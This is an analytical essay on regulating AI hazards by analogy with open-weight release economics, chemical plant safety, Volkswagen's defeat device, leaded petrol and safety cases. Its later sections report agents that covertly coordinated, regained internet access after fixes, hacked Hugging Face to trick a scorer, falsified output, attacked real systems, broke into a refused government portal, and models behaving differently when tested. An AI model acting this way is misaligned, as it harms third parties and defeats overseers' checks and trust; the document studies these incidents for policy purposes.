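A company that publishes a model's weights releases them only once, so E is zero in every later year. But copies of a file don't decay, and anyone who has one can make more, so the stock can grow without further release. In March 2023 somebody leaked the weights of Meta's LLaMA model, which the company had offered only to approved researchers. Meta sent takedown requests to websites, but people kept passing the file directly to each other.

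Destroying every copy of a published AI model is physically possible but too expensive. The police would have to search private computers all over the world and could never be sure they had found every copy.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) says in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that a developer that releases a model's weights can no longer monitor users, ban them, improve the safeguards or withdraw the model, which creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". Training the model to refuse dangerous requests helps little, since fine-tuning can often undo it. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers repeated their requests.

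Permanence is also one of the attractions of open weights. If a hospital builds on an open-weight model, the developer can't change the model or switch it off, and patients' data can stay in the building.

The number of copies doesn't determine how much harm they do. A given model matters less once attackers can get a better one, although the better one then poses the danger. A model also becomes less dangerous if defenders repair the weaknesses it can exploit, and how long that takes depends on the harm. A software company may close a security hole in days. A model that explains how to make a virus stays useful to an attacker until somebody develops and distributes a vaccine, or stops suppliers from selling the materials.

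AISI treats the lag between closed and open-weight models as time for defenders to prepare. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, also estimates this lag in *Open-weight models*, as does Raschka (2026) in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*. All three look for the date when closed models reached a level similar to that of the open-weight models.

| Published | Source | Ability | Lag |
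|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | Overall | about 3 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Overall | 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| December 2026 | Raschka | Benchmark scores | 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, 177 for Amazon Ergo |

AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months in hacking through most of 2025, so by its tests the gap had narrowed. Epoch AI's later figure does not show further narrowing, though the two organisations use different tests. The lag also varies between skills. CAISI, the American government's AI testing body, found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model from June 2026, matched a closed model from December 2025 overall and one from February 2026 at hacking. The newer Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 in a joint test by the British and American institutes. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails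 frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that it was still far behind the leading American models at offensive hacking.

A few months may not be enough to prepare. On 29 October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes, but users had not yet received them. Publishing a fix can therefore reveal a weakness to attackers before users are protected.

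For now, the hardware needed to run large open-weight models limits exposure. *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (Tom's Hardware) reports that Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes and that one recommended set-up uses at least 64 specialised chips. The best open-weight model that fits on a single chip scores much lower. But an attacker can rent chips, and Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer catch up with the frontier within a year.

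Published weights therefore resemble the slow-clearing pollutant where defence is difficult, as with biological weapons, and the fast-clearing one where defenders can repair the damage quickly. A regulator can't take a single value of d from the model itself, because d depends on what other people do.

### The value of waiting

Waiting can be better than taking an irreversible step, even if the step would be worthwhile on average. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, worked this out for environmental decisions, as did the economist Claude Henry in the same year. Arrow and Fisher imagined officials deciding whether to let loggers clear a redwood forest. Officials who wait can still allow logging later, but they can't get the forest back once it has been cleared.

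A developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights faces a similar choice. Suppose publication brings benefits worth 10 in each of two periods. The model has a 20 percent chance of proving harmful, in which case the second period brings a loss of 60 instead.

| Decision | Period 1 | Period 2 if harmless | Period 2 if harmful | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish now, irreversibly | 10 | 10 | −60 | 6 |
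| Wait one period, then publish only if harmless | 0 | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Release now, recall if harmful | 10 | 10 | 0 | 18 |
| Never release | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Irreversible publication is worth 10 + 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 60 = 6, so it passes a simple cost-benefit test. Waiting gives up the first 10 but avoids the loss, and is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. Release with recall is worth 10 + 8 = 18. A company that runs a model only on its own computers has roughly this last option, provided it notices the danger before the damage happens.

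Economists measure the value of waiting in two ways. *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) explains how they are related. The quasi-option value is the value of learning to someone who has waited. Without new information, a developer who had waited would not publish in the second period, because the expected result would be 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 60 = −4. Learning the truth raises the value of waiting from 0 to 8, so the quasi-option value is 8. The other measure, from investment theory, is the net gain from waiting over acting now, which is 8 − 6 = 2.

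Waiting is better than publishing at once only if the developer can find out whether the model is harmful without publishing it. If only publication would reveal this, the alternative is never to publish, which is worth 0, less than the 6 from publishing at once. An imperfect test may not be enough. If the test never flags a harmless model but misses some harmful ones, waiting for its result is better than publishing at once only if the test catches more than five in six of the harmful models.

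Developers can learn something in advance by running private trials, like the one with novices in a Boston laboratory. They can also learn from closed models, which they could have withdrawn, because people have usually used these for months before an open-weight model of similar ability appears. But the closed models had filters, and outsiders could not retrain them freely, so a few months without incident would be weak evidence about a model without those limits.

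Waiting is also worth less if competitors don't wait. If another developer is about to publish an equally capable model, holding back gives up some of the benefits and may not prevent any of the harm. A government can make all the developers in its own country wait, but not those abroad.

### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is the view that serious possible harm can justify action before the evidence is conclusive. The best-known version is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which representatives of 178 nations signed in 1992, according to Percival's *Risk, Uncertainty and Precaution*. Under Principle 15, when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, governments may not use the lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Stronger versions put the burden of proof on whoever creates the risk and require regulation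 even if nobody can show that significant harm is likely.

In the example, the Rio version rules out the bad argument that nobody needs to check the model because it will probably be harmless. It doesn't settle whether to publish when no check is possible. Under a strong version, the developer may not publish until it has shown the model to be safe. This policy is better if a test will soon show whether the model is safe (8 instead of 6), but worse if no test can (0 instead of 6). The loss is largest when recall is possible, because the developer would still have to wait and would get 8 instead of 18.

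Precaution looks better when nobody knows the probability of harm. If it could be anywhere from 5 to 50 percent, publishing at once is worth 16.5 at the low end and −15 at the high end, while waiting to learn whether publication would cause harm is worth 9.5 and 5. A government that mainly wants to avoid the worst result will wait.

Sunstein objects in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) that the strong version of the principle is "literally paralyzing", because every option, including doing nothing, creates a risk. A country that cuts its use of fossil fuels may build more nuclear plants, which have their own dangers.

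Precaution can also do irreversible harm. In his 2008 paper, Sunstein describes American courts that used to presume in favour of stopping a project when somebody alleged environmental damage. They made an exception if stopping it would do lasting damage, for example if closing a logging road would leave diseased trees in a forest to spread infection. Delaying an AI model that helps researchers find medicines could similarly mean that patients die in the meantime.

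Percival replies that Sunstein and other critics are attacking a straw man, because the principle doesn't determine how strict a rule should be, and the European Commission's guidelines on it call for proportionate measures and endorse cost-benefit analysis. He adds that American regulators have mostly acted only after harm had become obvious, so they have not usually been too cautious. He is right about the Rio version, but because it leaves strictness open, a government could not use it to decide whether the developer in the example may publish.

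The option calculation is a better answer to Sunstein's objection because it includes the benefit lost by waiting. The developer who waits permanently loses the first-period benefit of 10, and waiting is still the better choice, but it would not be if that benefit were 13.

Sunstein (2006) himself defends a narrower principle in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, which recommends precautions against the worst case when the outcome could be catastrophic. He argues that people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of such losses, and that politicians put off measures that cost money now and bring benefits much later. In some cases, nobody can also assign a probability at all. When someone can, the size of the loss alone may justify precautions. If the harmful outcome in the example were −10,000 instead of −60, a chance of about 1 in 500 would be enough to make immediate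 publication worse than never publishing.

Restricting the principle to catastrophes removes most of the paralysis, since few delays are catastrophic. Someone who expects advanced AI to prevent a pandemic could still call delay a catastrophe, and a government would then have to compare the two dangers. But that argument is a weak one for publishing a particular model's weights, because the developer could provide most of the same benefits by running the model on its own computers and keep the ability to withdraw it.

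### No second trial

Regulators have learned about hazards mostly by trial and error. Congress passed the Superfund law after Love Canal and created the Toxics Release Inventory after Bhopal. Parson recounts in *Social Control of Technological Risks* that millions of dirty cars were on the road before people began to clean them up. Scientists did not work out how exhaust turned into smog over Los Angeles until the 1950s. Parson considers the usual pattern, in which regulation starts late and catches up, a success only if the environment does not suddenly collapse or change irreversibly in the meantime.

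Trial and error works only if people survive to find out what went wrong and do something different. Extinction would leave no survivors, and no courts where anyone could sue. It also defeats a common argument for delay, which Sunstein takes from the economist Thomas Schelling, that it makes no sense for people today to pay for the problems of future generations who will be richer. That argument may be reasonable for a polluted lake, but it doesn't apply to extinction because it assumes that there will be future generations.

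A good safety record is poor evidence about the risk of extinction. People will always find that humanity has survived so far, however high the risk was, because otherwise they would not exist. Even without this problem, a short record is weak evidence about small risks. Suppose each of ten successive AI models carried a 1 percent chance of ending humanity. The chance of surviving all ten would be about 90 percent (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90). If the risk were 1 in 10,000 per model, the chance would be about 99.9 percent. Survival is likely in both cases, so ten releases without a disaster would do little to show how large the risk had been.

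Parson discusses three kinds of research that some experts thought might cause a catastrophe on this scale: early genetic engineering, experiments to make dangerous flu viruses more transmissible, and collisions in particle accelerators. Scientists paused the genetic engineering while they assessed the danger, then continued under stricter laboratory rules. The accelerator experiments also went ahead after an assessment. Nothing terrible happened, but Parson doesn't think this proves the assessments were sound, because they may have been a formality and people may have been lucky.

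Regulators can still learn from smaller failures, such as the attack on Hugging Face, but AI researchers disagree about how much. Pessimists argue that a model able to overpower humanity would differ in many ways from any model that people can safely test, so a safeguard that worked on weaker models would probably fail for an unforeseen reason. Others reply that the models may be alike in the ways that matter, especially if abilities grow gradually, and that pessimists should explain which difference would defeat the safeguard. That is a fair demand in a debate, but a regulator's failure to identify such a difference doesn't show that none exists.

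Engineers have a similar problem with a new dam, which they fill slowly while they watch for leaks. Most dams pass this test, but Teton Dam in Idaho collapsed in June 1976, eight months into its first filling, and killed 11 people. Investigators examined the remains, and two years later Congress passed a law to make other federal dams safer.

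## A hazard that can act

The water behind Teton Dam escaped through cracks in the rock and washed away the dam's earth core. Engineers who had known about the cracks could have predicted the water's route. Safety rules for chemical plants depend on predictions like this, because a gas can escape only through openings that engineers can list in advance. An AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by operating software, may find an opening that nobody listed.

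### Seveso and Bhopal

On Saturday 10 July 1976, a reactor at a chemical factory near Seveso in northern Italy overheated, hours after workers had stopped it for the weekend. A safety disc burst, and a cloud containing dioxin drifted over nearby towns. The authorities did not learn about the dioxin for more than a week, and the first families left 16 days after the accident. Nobody died immediately, but nearly 200 people, mostly children, developed a severe skin disease, and officials had tens of thousands of animals slaughtered.

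On the night of 2 December 1984, water got into a tank in Bhopal that held about 40 tonnes of methyl isocyanate, a chemical used to make pesticides. The reaction drove the gas out over the city. It killed more than 2,000 people almost immediately, and some estimates of the eventual death toll exceed 15,000.

The Bhopal plant had several safeguards against such a leak. Managers had switched off the refrigeration months earlier. The flare meant to burn escaping gas was out of service, the scrubber meant to neutralise it could not handle so much gas, and the water jets did not reach high enough.

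The European Community adopted the first Seveso directive in 1982 and tightened it in 1996 and 2012. In 1990, the US Congress called for two sets of rules. OSHA's process-safety standard of 1992 protects workers inside the plant, and EPA's risk-management rule of 1996 protects the neighbours.

### How a plant contains its chemicals

These rules depend first on how much of a substance is on site. The current Seveso directive imposes its strictest duties on anyone who stores more than 0.15 tonnes of methyl isocyanate, and the Bhopal tank held over 250 times as much. A company may store more than this threshold, but it can avoid the strictest duties by storing less. After Bhopal, some manufacturers changed their processes to use up the chemical as soon as they made it.

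Engineers put several barriers between the substance and the public, such as a cooling system, an alarm, a relief valve and a scrubber. To find out which barriers a plant needs, a team goes through the drawings pipe by pipe and asks what would happen if there were no flow, too much flow or flow in the wrong direction. American plants must update this hazard analysis every five years.

A plant can also become dangerous when somebody alters it. In 1974, workers at Flixborough, in England, replaced a leaking reactor with an improvised pipe, and nobody properly calculated whether it would hold. The pipe burst two months later, and the explosion killed 28 people. American rules now require a review of such changes, even temporary ones, before they take effect, under a procedure called management of change.

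Emergency plans cover what happens when the barriers fail. Nobody had told the people of Bhopal that a wet cloth over the face would give some protection. Companies must also learn from near misses. The American standard gives them 48 hours to begin investigating any event that could reasonably have led to a catastrophic release, even if nothing escaped.

There is some evidence that this works. The EPA counted about 1,500 reportable accidents between 2004 and 2013 at the plants its rule covers, or 150 a year, and 488 between 2016 and 2020, or just under 100 a year. But plants report their own accidents, and there is no similar group of unregulated plants to compare them with. An explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers in 2005, although the rules applied there. Managers had been reassured by a low rate of personal injuries, such as falls, but that rate is a poor guide to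 the risk of an explosion. In 2013 a fertiliser depot in West, Texas, blew up and killed 15 people, and neither American rule covered the ammonium nitrate that exploded.

### Three barriers that each fail once in a hundred times

Suppose a plant's cooling fails once in ten years, and three further barriers each fail 1 time in 100. If the barriers fail independently, all three fail together 1 time in a million (0.01³), so the plant should have a release once in 10 million years.

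Barriers can fail together even when the substance is passive, as they did at Bhopal. The plant was losing money, and spending cuts weakened several safeguards at once. Engineers call this a common-cause failure and try to estimate how often it happens. If one barrier failure in ten has a cause that disables all three barriers, the chance that they all fail is about 0.1 × 0.01, or 1 in 1,000. The expected time between releases is now 10,000 years.

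An AI agent chooses each action in light of what happened after the last one, and getting past one barrier may give it an ability, a password or some information that helps with the next. Chemical barriers are not always independent either, but a gas moves along routes that physics determines, and getting past one barrier does not make it any better at getting past another. A valve's failure rate last year is also a fair guide to its failure rate this year, whereas a rate measured with one AI model may be far too low for its successor.

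The table shows how much this matters for three barriers that each fail 1 time in 100. The last column is calculated for 1,200 separate attempts, roughly the number of agents involved in the Hugging Face incident.

| How the barriers fail | All three fail in one attempt | At least one breach in 1,200 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1 percent |
| One failure in ten disables all three | about 1 in 1,000 | 70 percent |
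| Once the first fails, each of the others fails half the time | 1 in 400 | 95 percent |
| Always together | 1 in 100 | almost 100 percent |

The percentages in the last column are calculated as if the attempts were independent. Copies of one model might all try the same thing, which would lower the percentages, or share what they learn, which would raise them.

OpenAI's technical report on the incident makes a similar point without the numbers, warning that agents can combine weaknesses into routes that people miss when they assess each weakness separately. A hazard analysis that goes through a plant pipe by pipe would miss combinations in the same way. The report recommends overlapping, independent controls, so that an agent would have to defeat all of them at once.

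Independence is hard to achieve if one of the barriers is itself an AI model, because the hazard can sway it with arguments, as smoke cannot sway a smoke detector. METR used AI to help analyse what OpenAI's agents had done. *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, in The Indian Express, reports that METR's chief scientist found this AI "very credulous". It used models similar to the agents', and their reasoning often swayed it.

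Industry has experience with threats that choose their route, such as saboteurs and burglars. American nuclear plants regularly test their guards against teams of mock attackers, since failure rates can't predict what a real attacker might try. OpenAI similarly recommends that companies use AI agents to keep attacking their own defences. Mock attacks are a better model for containing agents than the calculation for valves, although passing such a test shows only that a plant can stop those particular attackers.

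### What the agents did in 2026

The attack on Hugging Face began with a test in which OpenAI's agents had to break into software. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recounts that in May, during training, agents that were supposed to work separately had started leaving each other messages on a shared internal system. An internal team noticed some of this late that month, but the people who dealt with an outage in early July did not understand its significance. OpenAI rebuilt the system, which erased the messages, and resumed testing. By 8 July agents had set up a new message board and regained access to the internet. They broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, and OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July.

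Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, examined about 1,300 transcripts. One of them, Greenblatt (2026), reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents used the message board and 700 joined the attack. The goal agents gave most often in their written reasoning was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it.

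Most of these agents had already got the answer to their task by cheating, and they expected the scorer to reject it. OpenAI says its scorer did not run the check they expected, so the attack gained them nothing. OpenAI also found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. These made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

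After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs, the first in April, in which its models broke into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with the contractor that ran the tests had left the connection open.

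The three models behaved differently when they saw signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised this in all four of its runs and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 suspected it, then persuaded itself that everything was simulated. It published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. An unreleased research model stopped once it realised its target was real. Anthropic warns against concluding much from three incidents. Neither of the two organisations Anthropic had managed to reach had noticed the break-in.

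In the third case, an OpenAI agent was researching Australian medical spending, not taking a hacking test, when it broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, early on 19 June local time. The portal had refused the agent access to some information. In Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese says the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer". Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) says this may be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had seen patient records, and ministers described the impact as relatively minor.

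The response was slow, as it had been at Seveso. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the timeline from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August but did not notify the Australians until 10 September, when it wrote to an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff saw the message almost 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office heard about it after nine days.

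### Carelessness or a new kind of hazard

Much of this looks like ordinary carelessness. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or did not act on several warnings. Anthropic left a connection open and did not check it. The Medicare portal was an old system, and OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, calls the breach "not super-sophisticated" in Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Anthropic considers its own incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model's behavior does not match what its developers intend.

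If that is the whole explanation, chemical safety already has most of the remedies. A rule on near misses would have required OpenAI to investigate the message board in May. Management-of-change procedures might have led Anthropic and its contractor to check the connection before the tests began. With an emergency plan, OpenAI would have known whom to call in Canberra. Giving an agent only the access its task requires is equivalent to limiting the amount of a chemical stored on a site.

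Others think this would not be enough. OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot" and attributes it partly to the agents' persistence on tasks that seemed impossible and their readiness to adopt each other's goals. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers say better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

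The companies' own judgements are weak evidence for either view, because each suits the company that made it. An operational failure is easier for Anthropic to fix than a flaw in its models, and a warning to the whole world draws attention away from what OpenAI failed to do in May. The agents' later behaviour is more informative. OpenAI rebuilt its internal system in early July, and within days agents had found new ways to communicate and to reach the internet. Gas in a factory doesn't respond this way when a corroded valve is replaced. Carelessness may explain why the agents were able to get around the changes, but it doesn't explain why they tried.

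The Medicare case also supports the view that the hazard is new, even though the breach was technically simple. Nobody had asked the agent to hack anything. Most researchers would have stopped when the portal refused them, but the agent responded by breaking in. Anthropic's incidents best fit the explanation from carelessness, because a closed connection would probably have prevented all of them. Even there, Opus 4.7 continued after recognising that it was attacking a real company.

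Both explanations can be true, since carelessness usually gave the agents their first opening and their own choices determined how far they got. A regulator could therefore now require the measures used in chemical plants, without relying on the very low accident rates that engineers calculate for independent barriers.

### Cars that recognised the test

Inspectors also need to know whether a product behaves the same way in use as it does under inspection. In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University reported measurements of diesel cars' emissions on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, although it had passed its laboratory test. The company had installed software, known as a defeat device, that detected the test and fully turned on the emission controls only during it. About 11 million cars worldwide had this software. In 2017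 Volkswagen pleaded guilty in the United States and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in penalties.

AI models can also recognise when they are being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that the best model, given one test and one real conversation, could pick out the test about 83 percent of the time, somewhat less often than people could. Experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research in the same year suggested that this awareness affects behaviour, because models secretly broke rules less often when they thought they were being tested.

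Suppose a model does something dangerous in 10 of every 1,000 tasks that it classifies as real, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 80 percent of tests, 1,000 tests will reveal about two dangerous actions instead of ten. If it recognises all of them, more tests of the same kind will reveal none.

At Volkswagen, people decided to cheat and wrote software to do it. An AI developer may not have intended its model to behave differently under test and may not know that it does. Heavy penalties deter deliberate fraud, but they cannot make an honest developer notice behavior that its tests don't reveal. A penalty would make more sense for a developer that concealed evidence of the problem.

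Measuring cars on the road applies better to AI. European regulators added road tests to their approval procedure after the scandal, and an AI regulator could likewise require developers to monitor models in real use. Monitoring would catch frequent, minor misbehaviour, but it would be a poor way to find out whether a model would cause a catastrophe, because it might detect nothing until the catastrophe happened.

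In Anthropic's incidents, its models mistook real systems for a test, which created a further danger with no parallel in the Volkswagen case. A car that mistook ordinary driving for a test would only run more cleanly than usual, but a model that treats a real company's computers as part of an exercise may attack them. Making tests more realistic, so that models cannot distinguish them from real use, could make this mistake more common, because real use would then look more like a test.

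The agents in the Hugging Face incident went further and interfered with the evidence. Greenblatt reports that more than 7 percent of the transcripts contained deliberately falsified output, although all the examples the investigators saw were trials that were easy to notice. The agents were mainly trying to fool the scorer and seldom seemed to be trying to deceive people. If they had succeeded, they would also have misled any inspector who relied on the same records.

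### Resistant bacteria and corn pests

Chemicals are passive, but regulators also deal with hazards that spread and adapt. Australian officials released cane toads in Queensland in 1935 to eat beetles in the sugar cane. The toads now occupy more than a million square kilometres, and those at the front of the invasion have evolved longer legs.

Medicine has a version of the three barriers. Suppose a patient carries a billion tuberculosis bacteria, and one in 10 million resists drug A. About 100 bacteria will survive that drug. If one in 10 million resists drug B, and the two resistances arise independently, only one bacterium in 100 trillion resists both, so the patient almost certainly has none. Doctors therefore give several drugs together. If they gave drug A first, the 100 survivors could multiply into another billion, and some of those would resist drug B.

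OpenAI's repairs in July were more like giving the drugs one after the other, since it closed the openings it knew about and then let the agents start again. Training can also act somewhat like natural selection. OpenAI found that it had rewarded some cheating while training a model that took part in the attack, and that such cheating became more frequent as training went on.

Regulators have tried to slow adaptation in pests as well. In 2003 farmers began planting maize that produces a poison against the corn rootworm. The EPA required them to plant some ordinary maize too, so that susceptible insects would survive and breed with resistant ones. Resistant rootworms still turned up in Iowa six years later, in 2009. By contrast, Greenblatt reports that within four hours OpenAI's agents had developed a cheat that worked across the whole test, and that they passed it on.

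Manheim's *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk* argues that the differences between pathogens and AI matter more than the similarities. Pathogens attack bodies, which change little and have evolved defences over a very long time. AI could do harm through computers, financial systems or political institutions, few of which were built to withstand such an attack. Laboratory workers who handle pathogens also have a personal reason to follow the rules, because they would be among the first to fall ill. In the July attack, by contrast, Hugging Face suffered most, not OpenAI's researchers.

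Some of Manheim's other contrasts are out of date. He wrote that no body existed to receive reports of AI incidents, but California now has one, and New York will have one from January. Commenters on the essay objected that pathogens attack crops and ecosystems as well as people, and that immunologists understand much less than he implied. One argued that nobody can say whether two things are alike in general, only whether a difference between them undermines a particular conclusion. Manheim largely accepted this for careful comparisons, but his target was the sweeping claim that governments should regulate AI as they regulate pathogens.

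Some of what people call new about AI agents is familiar from bacteria and insects, which also spread without help, adapt to safeguards, and can defeat several safeguards if people apply them one at a time. But bacteria and insects adapt through random variation over many generations, whereas an agent can read a safeguard's documentation, work out a weakness and explain it to a thousand other agents the same afternoon. Applying independent measures together, as in tuberculosis treatment, still makes sense for AI, but regulators can't expect to have years before resistance appears.

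### Safety cases and resident inspectors

When a regulator cannot list every danger in advance, it can require the company to make a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain began requiring one for each offshore oil and gas installation after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988.

A safety case for an AI test might begin with the claim that no agent can reach an outside system during the test. The developer would support this with narrower claims, such as that the test has no connection to the internet, that monitoring would detect an attempt to create one, and that staff would stop the test within minutes. Each claim would need evidence. The developer would also have to explain why the barriers would not all fail together, which a list of controls does not do. At Anthropic, the first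 claim would have been false, and a proper check would have shown this.

Kierans and colleagues think better catalogues of AI risks are making it easier to transfer safety cases from nuclear power to AI. They also cite research that used hazard-analysis methods from aviation and medical devices to find real problems in machine-learning systems, though the methods were workable only with continuous monitoring after release. As a warning, they cite Japan, where nuclear regulation before the 2011 Fukushima disaster allowed people to follow procedures while ignoring uncomfortable facts.

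Britain had a similar experience with the Nimrod, a military aircraft. One caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. An official review found that the aircraft's safety case, finished the year before, was full of errors because the people who wrote it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. An AI developer writing its own safety case under pressure to release a model could easily make the same assumption.

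None of the four AI laws requires a safety case by that name. The European Union's voluntary code of practice comes closest. Before putting a model on the market, signatories must report to the EU's AI Office why they consider its systemic risks acceptable. A test of an unreleased model, such as the one that led to the Hugging Face attack, can take place before that report exists.

An inspector who works at the site could check the documents against what happens there. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations resident inspectors at American nuclear power plants, where they can go wherever they need to uninvited. They move on after some years so that they do not become too friendly with the staff. Resident inspectors can still miss serious damage. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which had resident inspectors, discovered that acid had eaten through about 15 centimetres of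 steel in the reactor's lid and left only a thin lining to hold the pressure.

The equivalent for AI would be an embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside a developer for long periods. As of December 2026, none of the four laws provides for one, and outsiders get access only on the developers' terms. The METR and Redwood researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises. Their agreement limited them to studying the agents' behaviour, with nearly all the data from a single week, and excluded whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked. They took no payment, which gave them one less reason to please the company but doesn't give them a right to return.

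The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes METR's proposal that developers log all such incidents and that independent researchers lead or review the investigation of the worst ones. The researchers would be able to run the models involved and examine their training data. In May METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, so there would be many near misses to study. Australia is considering compulsory reports of security incidents involving AI and plans an AI safety law for 2027. In the United States, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wants to require developers to report every containment failure.

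Embedded evaluators would also have far more to read than inspectors at a power plant. Reading the transcripts of Anthropic's 141,006 test runs at ten minutes each would take one person about 13 years of full-time work. A random sample of 1,000 would have had about a 4 percent chance of including any of the six runs in which a model broke into a real system. Evaluators would therefore need AI to choose what they read, and that AI might be as credulous as METR's. It would have taken far less time to check before the tests whether the supposedly sealed environment could reach the internet.

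## When the hazard is also the product

Nobody at OpenAI wanted its agents to break into Hugging Face, but customers pay for agents that can find hidden weaknesses in software. A security team testing its own company's network needs much the same skill as an intruder, so a rule that made models worse at breaking into networks would also make them less useful to those customers. Toxic waste is different because nobody wants it. A factory that degreases metal parts would gladly produce less spent solvent, and a rule that cuts the waste costs the factory money but helps almost everyone else.

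In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) find a similar problem in the comparison with nuclear weapons. Governments can let a country run reactors but forbid it to enrich uranium to bomb grade, because power stations don't need bomb-grade uranium. They argue that AI has no such dividing line, since a system that helps chemists make medicines could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent.

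Products that people valued are therefore a better precedent than waste. Changing Lanes' *Mustard Gas, Dynamite, Leaded Gasoline, and A.I* (2024) includes one hopeful example, mustard gas, which governments outlawed in 1925, only twelve years after a laboratory accident showed what it could do. But the 1925 agreement banned only its use in war, and Italy used it in Ethiopia ten years later. Governments also gave up little, because mustard gas had no use outside war at the time. Leaded petrol and the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer are harder cases, since both were part of everyday life.

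### Leaded petrol

In early car engines, petrol often ignited too soon, which wasted power and damaged the engine. In 1921 Thomas Midgley, a chemist at General Motors, found that tetraethyl lead prevented this "knocking". Less than a teaspoonful per gallon was enough. Leaded petrol first went on sale in Dayton, Ohio, in February 1923, and General Motors and Standard Oil of New Jersey soon set up a joint company, Ethyl, to sell the additive.

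Doctors had known for centuries that lead was poisonous, and Midgley took time off in 1923 to recover from lead poisoning. In October 1924 five workers at a Standard Oil refinery in New Jersey died after hallucinations and convulsions. Others died at plants in Ohio and New Jersey. Midgley responded by washing his hands in tetraethyl lead, the petrol additive, in front of reporters. Several cities and states banned leaded petrol, and Ethyl suspended sales.

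On 20 May 1925 the US Surgeon General held a conference on whether sales should resume. A representative of Ethyl called the additive a "gift of God" that would make the country's oil last longer. Alice Hamilton, Harvard's expert on industrial poisons, warned of a danger to public health. Everyone agreed that the concentrated liquid could kill factory workers, but nobody had measured what small amounts in exhaust fumes would do to millions of people over decades. A committee then examined 252 men in Ohio, mostly drivers and garage workers, and found no good grounds for a ban. It warned that harm might still appear after longer exposure and wanted the government to keep studying the risk. Sales resumed in 1926, and the government left most of the research to the industry.

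Robert Kehoe, Ethyl's medical adviser, had said at the conference that the company would give up the additive if anyone showed that it endangered the public. That put the burden of proof on the critics, but for about forty years most of the research on leaded petrol and health came from a laboratory that Kehoe ran at the University of Cincinnati. Ethyl, General Motors and DuPont financed it.

Kehoe found lead in everyone he examined, including Mexican villagers who lived far from traffic but ate from lead-glazed pottery. He concluded that lead was a natural part of the body and did no harm below 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood. American health officials now follow up children once their level reaches 3.5.

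Kehoe had compared contaminated people with other contaminated people, so the usual level of lead looked natural. The geochemist Clair Patterson discovered the mistake through his work using lead to calculate the age of the Earth. He had to build an exceptionally clean laboratory because lead from outside kept getting into his samples. In 1965 he argued that Americans typically carried about 100 times the natural amount. He also found several hundred times as much lead in modern Greenland snow as in ancient ice. He lost funding from the oil industry, and in 1971 the National Research Council left him off its panel on lead in the air.

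The psychiatrist Herbert Needleman supplied the evidence on children. In 1979 he reported that, among pupils near Boston, those with the most lead in their milk teeth scored about four points lower on intelligence tests than those with the least, after adjusting for differences between their families. None of the children had obvious lead poisoning. Two scientists who had been witnesses for lead companies later accused him of misconduct, but the investigations found none.

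Casper and colleagues see a similar dependence in AI research. They cite a study which found that most of the computer science professors it examined had worked for large technology companies or received money from them. The resemblance to Kehoe's laboratory is only partial, because outsiders can test any model that is on sale, but for unreleased models they depend on the developer, as critics of lead once depended on Ethyl.

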